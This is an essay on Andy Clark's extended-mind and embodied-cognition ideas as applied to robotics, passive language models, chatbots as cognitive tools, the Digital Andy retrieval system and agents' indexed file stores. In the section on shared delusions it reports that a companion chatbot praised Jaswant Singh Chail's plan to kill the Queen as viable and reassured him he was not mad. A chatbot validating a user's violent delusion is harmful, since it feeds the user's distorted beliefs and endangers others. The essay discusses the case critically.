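Suppose the elbow starts at 30 degrees and the command should turn it at 100 degrees per second. After 70 milliseconds, the emulator's estimate is 37 degrees. If the elbow needs to be at 35 degrees by then, the brain can slow the movement at once, long before any signal arrives from the joint. Engineers use the same method in chemical plants, where a controller that waited for readings would add the next chemical too late.

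The emulator can also run "off-line", with the muscles switched off, and Grush developed a theory that people form mental images this way. In an early demonstration by Bartlett Mel, a simulated robot learned to predict its next view of a wire-frame shape from its present view and its motor command. It then stopped moving, shut out new input and used the same network to simulate rotating the shape and zooming in on it. If brains work like this, an ability that evolved for smooth reaching could have made planning possible without a great evolutionary leap.

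Anti-representationalists can accept that the emulator exists but refuse to call it a representation. Timothy van Gelder had argued that a steam engine's governor, whose spinning arms rise as the engine speeds up and close the valve, regulates speed without representing it. The arms and the engine continually affect each other, and equations describe the whole arrangement. The emulator could be treated as another system of that sort. Clark answered that the equations leave out what the parts of the network stand for. Once we know that a particular unit stands for the angle of the elbow, we can explain why it has its connections and see that a look-up table could do the same job.

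That reply shows that describing the circuit in terms of representation is useful to people who study it. Clark could also give a better reason, which is that the governor's arms respond only to the engine's actual speed, whereas the emulator operates before the feedback exists.

The timing evidence for the emulator is weaker than it looks, because springy muscles and tendons can absorb some errors without any signal, and spinal reflexes are faster than deliberate corrections. Clark should be sympathetic to this, since he praised one-legged hopping robots whose controllers rely on the rebound of the leg. But he had other evidence for the emulator. Damage to the cerebellum makes a reaching hand oscillate, as one would expect if the damage had disabled a predictor, and the cerebellum is also active when people imagine moving.

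Clark thought that even a real emulator might not count as a representation. He considered one that always runs just ahead of an arm's movement and can never run off-line, by itself. He allowed that it might count, but only if someone could show that its states stand in for the arm and do not merely carry information about it. So on his view prediction alone doesn't establish representation, and the case for it rests mostly on off-line use. He also held that inner models get their content from the creature's interactions with the world. In his slides, he summarized the two requirements as "coupling + offline use = cognition".

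### What roboticists took from Clark

Clark's use of robotics is better documented than his influence on roboticists. In *Beyond the Flesh*, he drew on Barbara Webb's robot cricket, which finds a mate's call and moves towards it, as one of the field's "more impressive demonstrations". Billing (2010), in *Cognitive Perspectives on Robot Behavior*, found "similar ideas" in the extended mind and in the robotics of Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, but this similarity is not evidence that Clark influenced them. In *Intelligence with Representation*, Steels argued that robots may need no symbolic representations for much sensorimotor skill but do need them for higher cognition. Clark and Toribio had already concluded something close to this, but a roboticist could easily have reached the same view by building robots.

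Clark helped apply active inference to natural and artificial embodied cognition in a paper he wrote with Friston and others for *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), which combines active inference with a design meant to be interpretable, cites that paper.

*Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* (Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso, 2025) is the clearest recent example of Clark's influence. Giulio Sandini helped develop the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that many laboratories use to study learning. He and his co-authors cite *Being There*, the 1999 article and the paper on the extended mind. They draw on Clark's arguments that a robot that must build a detailed model of a changing world before acting will often act too late, and that people get by with surprisingly little information.

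From this they argue for "baby" robots that start with few abilities, store selected episodes of their own experience, rehearse actions with a model of their body, and learn alongside a human tutor. They oppose the approach of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, which builds on a large language model and learns from text, images, video and simulated data. They admit they have not yet combined their components into a working whole. They also use the term "extended mind" more loosely than Clark does. They introduce it as the belief that the environment plays an active role in driving cognition, which someone who held only the embedded view could accept.

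*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) also cites Clark, for predictive processing and for a paper he wrote with two of its authors. Much of the rest draws on other sources, including James Gibson's idea that animals perceive possibilities for action. Clark has therefore influenced current robotics, most visibly in arguments about which robots to build.

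### Passive AI

Clark applied the same ideas to chatbots in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024), an essay for TIME. Brains and text-trained models both learn to predict, he wrote, but brains predict in order to choose actions. A person can learn that a cat and the furniture go together by seeing them every day, but learns what causes wailing and scratching by treading on the cat's tail.

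A chatbot has only what Clark called a "verbal fossil trail" of such events. He compared the chatbot to a person who has a vast library of past experiments but cannot run a new one. He did not think this cut the model off from the world, since words describe how things look, taste and sound. But he thought people understand a sentence about a scratching cat because they have learned what actions do.

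Clark also listed as a difference that living things predict their own thirst and hunger in time to prevent them, so some of their predictions matter to their survival. People also use science, art and other shared practices to test their beliefs, and they think of themselves as having beliefs that could be wrong. Clark saw nothing in the AI systems of the time pushing them towards any of this, but he wrote that none of it was "obviously off-limits".

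*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which Clark and Friston co-wrote, makes the academic version of the case. Brains and generative AI both have models that generate predictions, but the paper argues that an organism uses its model to stay alive, so the model has to capture how the organism's actions will change what it senses. Each action then tests the model, and the errors keep it tied to the world. A passive system never runs these tests. The paper concludes that intervening on the world in this way is "essential to the development of genuine understanding".

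The claim that acting is "essential" is the hard part to defend. The fact that animals come to understand the world by acting shows only that this is one way to do it. Sandini and colleagues, who share Clark's view of passive AI, report that two-year-olds also infer causes by watching other people, then use what they infer to plan their own actions. A learner therefore need not have tested each causal belief for itself. Toddlers have bodies and a history of acting, though, so the example doesn't show that a system could learn everything by watching.

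Two of Clark's co-authors, Pezzulo and Paul Cisek, have since put the point more cautiously in a 2026 paper with colleagues. They review evidence that brains build abstract thought from machinery for movement. For instance, cells that track a rat's location also track the pitch of a sound when the rat has to steer the pitch to a target. But Pezzulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether passive training, meaning training on data that someone else has selected, will run into fundamental limits. They allow that active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of things like space.

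Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, raise a different worry, that a system that can't experiment may never get beyond what people already know. But they don't think it needs a physical body to experiment. For example, a digital sports coach could learn which advice works by giving advice and tracking how athletes perform.

### Agents that choose experiments

AI agents now run experiments, which the person in Clark's library could not do. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.30 times as efficient as the human expert baseline, needing about 43% as much computing power for comparable progress. The 95% confidence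 interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Efficiency on this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025. The tasks were deliberately easy to check and quick to give feedback, whereas many scientific problems are neither.

This meets most of Clark's condition about action, because the model intervenes and bases its next step on the result. It has no limbs, but the condition doesn't require them. Clark's own example of AI beginning to close the loop was software that posts advertisements and adjusts to how buyers respond.

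Clark did ask that a system be able to improve its own model of the world. Whether language models meet this condition depends on when the learning happens. When an agent works on a task, the results usually go into the text it is working from and leave the underlying network unchanged. But developers also train models on the outcomes of their actions, which does change the network. Pezzulo and colleagues noted in 2026 that this interactive training usually comes after a much longer passive phase. These systems therefore still begin passively, but "passive" no longer describes everything they do.

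The condition about bodily needs remains unmet. An agent with a limited computing budget has to economize, but its survival does not depend on its success, as a thirsty animal's does. It is less clear why understanding should require bodily needs. They may explain why anything matters to a creature, but an agent could presumably learn that cats scratch without needing water.

The condition about culture is partly met. An agent that proposes an explanation, designs a test and revises its conclusion is taking part in the practice of science, even if people set the problem. *TasteVal* measures how efficiently models do this. An efficiency score can't show whether the models also regard their conclusions as their own beliefs, as Clark said people do.

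### Life, consciousness and representation

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist also at Sussex, ties the mind more closely to the living body than Clark does. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He grants that today's AI systems are arguably intelligent in some ways and expects them to become more so. If he is right, an agent could keep improving at experiments without coming closer to being conscious. Clark set consciousness aside in the TIME essay as an "intractable" question for now, so he could accept Seth's view and keep everything he said there about knowledge and action.

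In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, first circulated in 2024, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models could have minds. They are concerned with beliefs and desires, not experience, so their view is compatible with Seth's. They use research on the models' inner workings to argue that language models meet the key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. They reject the objection that a system without senses cannot represent the world. They were less sure that the models had stable dispositions to act, which they thought beliefs and desires required. Agents that pursue a research problem through many experiments provide more evidence about this than the chatbots of 2024 did.

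Their real disagreement is with *Generating meaning*, and Clark's older work gives some support to each side. By the test he and Grush proposed, a language model does well on off-line use, because everything described in the text it processes is absent. It lacked coupling, the one ability the sunflower has. Language-model agents now have some coupling, but they acquired it last, whereas animals start with it. Clark's formula does not specify whether coupling or off-line use has to come first.

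## Can a mind include generative AI, and can an AI have an extended mind?

A chatbot could be part of a person's mind without having a mind of its own, just as Otto's notebook could be part of his. Clark took up this possibility in "Extending Minds with Generative AI", a 2025 comment in *Nature Communications*. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) reports Clark's claims that AI systems can in principle work as parts of an extended mind and that their users need extended cognitive hygiene, meaning critical habits in choosing and using the outside resources they think with. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) likewise interprets Clark as proposing language models as candidates for extension. A candidate still has to pass some test, and Clark devised his, the trust-and-glue conditions, with a notebook in mind.

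### Trust and glue for a chatbot

The resource must be reliably available, and its owner must typically consult it. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, but it may have changed since they last used it. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, describe how providers interrupt long conversations by capping the number of prompts, counting long threads more heavily against the user's allowance, and closing or summarizing conversations that reach their limit. Otto's notebook, by contrast, keeps the full text of what he writes in it. Memory features partly compensate for these interruptions, but Bye and Kuhlmann argue that they preserve a profile of the user and lose the user's work in progress.

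The information must also be easy to access, and a chatbot does well on this criterion. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) imagines an "LLM-Otto" who asks a chatbot for his favourite places in New York and gets an answer drawn from their earlier conversations. He uses the chatbot all the time and has come to trust it.

That trust is the remaining condition, automatic endorsement, and it is the most problematic one. LLM-Otto automatically endorses the chatbot's answers, but perhaps he shouldn't. Clark and Chalmers left open whether he must also have consciously endorsed the information in the past. LLM-Otto would fail that requirement, because a chatbot composes a new answer each time.

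These conditions apply only to standing beliefs. By the parity principle, a chatbot that fails them might still be part of its user's reasoning during an exchange.

### Automatic endorsement

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, see a conflict between Clark's conditions and good practice. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but language models can be confidently wrong, so a sensible user checks their output. That user fails the condition of automatic acceptance, so their mind does not extend into the model. Oddly, a careless user would meet the condition. Clark avoided this consequence in the case of Google by asking whether users *should* accept its results automatically, and by that test neither user qualifies.

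Margondai and colleagues call automatic endorsement the dominant way in which teams of people and AI fail. For example, they cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. But the rest of their evidence is less one-sided, and they later describe following bad advice and discounting good advice as symmetrical failures. On a test of diagnostic reasoning, doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with its help, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

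The largest synthesis they cite, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), covers 106 experiments. When the AI was better than the person, the pair did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. Automatic endorsement would have worked better in those experiments, because a person who accepted every answer would have matched the AI. Most of the experiments used simple systems older than today's language models, which are far more accurate. The underlying problem seems to be that people trust AI too much when it is unreliable and too little when it is reliable.

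Margondai and colleagues propose a new category, "adaptive extension", for tools that call for calibrated trust. Calibrating trust is sensible advice for using AI, but the proposal drops the requirement of automatic trust, which separated Otto's notebook from a book in his library. They would need another reason to count a source as part of the user's mind when the user keeps checking it.

With extended cognitive hygiene, a user might check a tool in advance by learning where it fails, then trust it without further thought where it has proved reliable. People already treat their own memories this way. Someone who is bad with names will double-check a name but not their own address.

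But a user needs some competence to do the checking. Adhikari compares the user to a manager who keeps handing work to a junior colleague and gradually loses the ability to tell whether the work is good. Adhikari suggests that chatbots should ask users to write a conclusion in their own words after several exploratory questions, or hide an answer until the user has tried to recall it. Adhikari's conceptual paper reports no data, and nobody has tested these ideas in this form.

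Evidence that AI erodes skill is mixed. Margondai and colleagues describe a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced endoscopists. After these doctors began using AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. In a meta-analysis of more than 400,000 older adults, Benge and Scullin (2025) found that technology use was associated with a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result concerns earlier technologies, which stored information and did calculations but did not compose their users' arguments.

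### Extenders, midtention and shared delusions

Other philosophers have looked for descriptions that fit AI better than the notebook does. In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced the term "AI extender" for an AI tool so closely integrated with a person's thinking that the person would lose an ability without it. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, give the example of a taxi driver who has learned a city entirely through a navigation app. She navigates excellently with the app but can hardly navigate without it. The extender has no autonomy, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold write the person and the tool together as one agent, A[E], whereas two collaborators would form a team, A + E.

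This keeps Clark's claim that a tool can be a proper part of a thinking system but drops the requirement of automatic endorsement. However, the driver's helplessness without the app shows only that she depends on it, which a defender of embedded cognition would accept. The definition also excludes a growing share of AI. An agent that chooses and interprets its own experiments would count as a collaborator, however much its user depended on it.

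*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) begins with a speaker trying to describe what is wrong with a philosopher's prose. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts the word and carries on. Software that completes sentences can make suggestions in the same way. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call such cases "midtended", between intended and extended. A generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author.

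They agree with Clark that things outside the body can be part of a cognitive process, but they reject the assumption that these things are passive. When people use a tool without noticing it, theorists of the extended mind often take this as a sign that the tool is closely integrated with the user. But a smart tennis racket that corrects the player's swing can go unnoticed without being closely integrated, since the player may feel in full control of a stroke that the racket partly determined.

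Midtention happens at a fine grain, with the person's words and the system's alternating within one piece of work. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class typing a request and receiving a whole essay as conversation, so much ordinary chatbot use falls outside their concept. The concept's weak point is the sense of authorship. They admit that people may adopt a suggestion from laziness, or from fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. Such a person could feel that they had written a sentence they would never have arrived at themselves.

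Osler keeps the idea that a tool can be part of how a person remembers, but treats it as a matter of degree. The more someone uses, trusts and personalizes a tool, the more their thinking, including their errors, is distributed across it. If LLM-Otto's chatbot adds an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" to his favourite places and shows him a generated photograph of himself there, he may come to remember visiting it. On Osler's account, this false memory spans Otto and the chatbot.

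Osler also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Chail had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin. It said it was impressed, called his plan viable and reassured him that he was not mad. An assessment after his arrest found that he had psychosis. A diary could have stored his plans, but the chatbot also seemed to share his view of the world. Osler suggests, while calling it speculation, that this apparent agreement may have helped turn a private delusion into action.

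The messages show what the chatbot wrote, but not what Chail would have done without it. One can also say that the delusion was Chail's alone and that the chatbot encouraged it. Osler thinks the practical lessons would still hold on that reading. One lesson concerns cognitive hygiene. A chatbot usually takes the user's account of a situation as its starting point, so asking it whether a belief is reasonable gives no independent check.

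### Changing or withdrawing the tool

If a chatbot is part of someone's mind, a company that alters the chatbot also interferes with the person. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that the user has a claim even if the chatbot is only scaffolding. They appeal to cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking. On their view, anyone who disrupts an environment where people are actively reasoning owes a justification proportionate to what the change cuts off. OpenAI's decision to retire its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Bye and Kuhlmann object that commentators treated users' protests as symptoms of dependence instead of as reports of a loss.

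This argument is stronger because it doesn't rely on the extended mind thesis. Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who similarly argue that the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether we call the tool part of the mind or an influence on it.

But dependence can also be a reason to stop using an AI. Telakivi and colleagues imagine a man called Reko who lets a digital assistant plan his days until his choices are no longer his own. Losing the assistant might give him back his independence, though by then he might have lost the skill of making decisions. So the argument supports giving users reasons and a chance to object, but not keeping every model running forever.

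Unnoticed changes to a tool may be worse than its withdrawal because the user can't respond to them. Osler retells a story by Robert Clowes in which an app replaces Otto's own list of favourite places with a general top ten. Otto keeps trusting the app, so the company's commercial policy now determines where he goes.

Otto owned his notebook, but a chatbot's provider typically controls the model, the app and the stored conversations. Telakivi and colleagues want people to be able to opt out, and they assign much of the responsibility to designers. Bye and Kuhlmann contrast an open-source group, whose code anyone can audit, with a monopoly that locks users into software they cannot inspect. Their topic is who has earned the right to judge users' experience, but the contrast is also a reason to prefer tools that users can examine and keep. Alternatively, users could own the stored material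 and rent the model. A system built from Clark's own writings shows that the two can be separated.

### Digital Andy

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches text from an outside store and adds it to a language model's prompt before the model answers. The system works as follows:

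1. The developers collected 58 publications with Clark as first author. After they removed notes, figures and reference lists, 979,769 words remained.
2. They cut the text into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections.
3. A second model turned each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
4. When a user asks a question, an app converts it into a list in the same way and finds the nearest passages, either 20 paragraphs or 5 sections.
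5. The app puts these passages and the question into one prompt, tells GPT-3.5 to answer as Clark, and displays the reply.

The app measures nearness by subtracting the two lists number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up:

d(q, c) = (q₁ − c₁)² + (q₂ − c₂)² + … + (q₁₅₃₆ − c₁₅₃₆)²

None of this changes the language model itself. The store also works with newer models, so its owner could change suppliers and keep it.

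In tests without retrieval, GPT-3.5 did not recognize Clark's term "wideware" and answered a question about Otto by explaining that the name is Germanic. It got both right with retrieval, but also without it when the developers told it to impersonate Clark. His work was evidently in its training data.

Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem. Otto needs his notebook because he can't remember the address, whereas GPT-3.5 already contained some of what the store offered. They reply that someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper might also be able to do it mentally, but the paper is still part of the process unless they ignore it. Digital Andy does seem to have used the passages it retrieved. One question concerned the Dark Room Problem, the puzzle of why a brain that tries to avoid surprise doesn't seek out a dark, empty room. The impersonating model connected this with predictive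 processing only when it had retrieval. The evidence is thin, since the developers recorded one answer per question and judged quality informally, but the verdict on Digital Andy doesn't depend on it.

The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system because of what the authors call the agency problem. Otto decides to open his notebook, but GPT-3.5 never initiates a search. The app takes the question, searches the store, writes the prompt and collects the answer, so one could just as well call GPT-3.5 an extension of the app. A footnote adds that the authors disagree about how much the agency problem matters and that the view in the text is the lead author's, so it would be a mistake to attribute the conclusion to Clark.

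There is room for that disagreement, because control over retrieval may be too much to require. A smell can bring back a memory that a person wasn't looking for, and the memory is still theirs. The verdict also depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to. If it is only the language model, it is passive. If it also includes the app and the store, it starts its own searches, but then the store is an ordinary part of it and nothing has been extended. Otto's skin marks a rough boundary beyond which his mind might extend, but software has no obvious equivalent.

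A model that starts its own memory searches avoids both problems. In a method called active RAG, the model drafts an answer, estimates the draft's quality from the probabilities of its words, and searches the store only if that estimate is low. The search then supplies something the model lacked, and the model itself started it. Smart and colleagues think such systems come closer to Otto, but they leave open whether theories of the extended mind should cover machines.

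### Agents with their own files

AI agents now also write intermediate results to named files and read them back later. Mainen asks how much it matters how such a store is organized. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, which Mainen treats as a single page. To find one item among N unordered pages, an agent reads (N + 1)/2 of them on average. With an index that divides the store b ways at each level, the agent needs at most log_b N reads, rounded up, plus one. For 1,000 pages and a ten-way index, that is at most 4 reads instead of an average of about 500. The difference grows during a long task because the agent keeps adding pages.

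In Mainen's experiments, GPT-4o-mini looked up random strings in a store of 500 items. It typically read 21 pages without an index and one page with an index. When Mainen scrambled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%. This is evidence that an outside structure was guiding the model, and it is better evidence than the Digital Andy tests gave. The newer GPT-5.4 needed only about 5 reads to search sorted pages without an index, but it too needed just one with an index.

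The results changed when the store held encyclopedia entries on familiar subjects. With a two-level index to 200 entries, GPT-4o-mini answered only 27% of questions correctly, and in most trials it used up its text allowance without opening a page of data. Mainen attributes this to the model answering from its training and bypassing the store, which would be the redundancy problem in practice. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same model scored 100% on 200 such entries when the index had only one level. Mainen tested GPT-5.4 only on random strings, so we don't know whether stronger models also bypass the store.

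Mainen concludes that an agent with an indexed store is a different cognitive system, partly made up of the store, provided the agent consults the store and treats it as authoritative. The theorem measures only how much the store helps, so it does not answer the coupling-constitution objection. The condition also brings back automatic endorsement, now as a requirement on a machine. The risk is similar, because an agent that defers to its files will follow a corrupted index to the wrong page.

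For practical purposes, Mainen recommends that language models build the index and that ordinary software follow it. The agency problem returns if the software determines when to look something up, but not if the model does, because the model then keeps the control that Digital Andy lacked.

If an AI agent writes its own notes, as Otto does, looks them up when it needs them and acts on them without checking, it is in some ways closer to Otto than a person using a chatbot is. The notes could be its beliefs only if it has beliefs at all. For readers who doubt that it does, Smart and colleagues suggest the term "extended computation" instead of "extended cognition".
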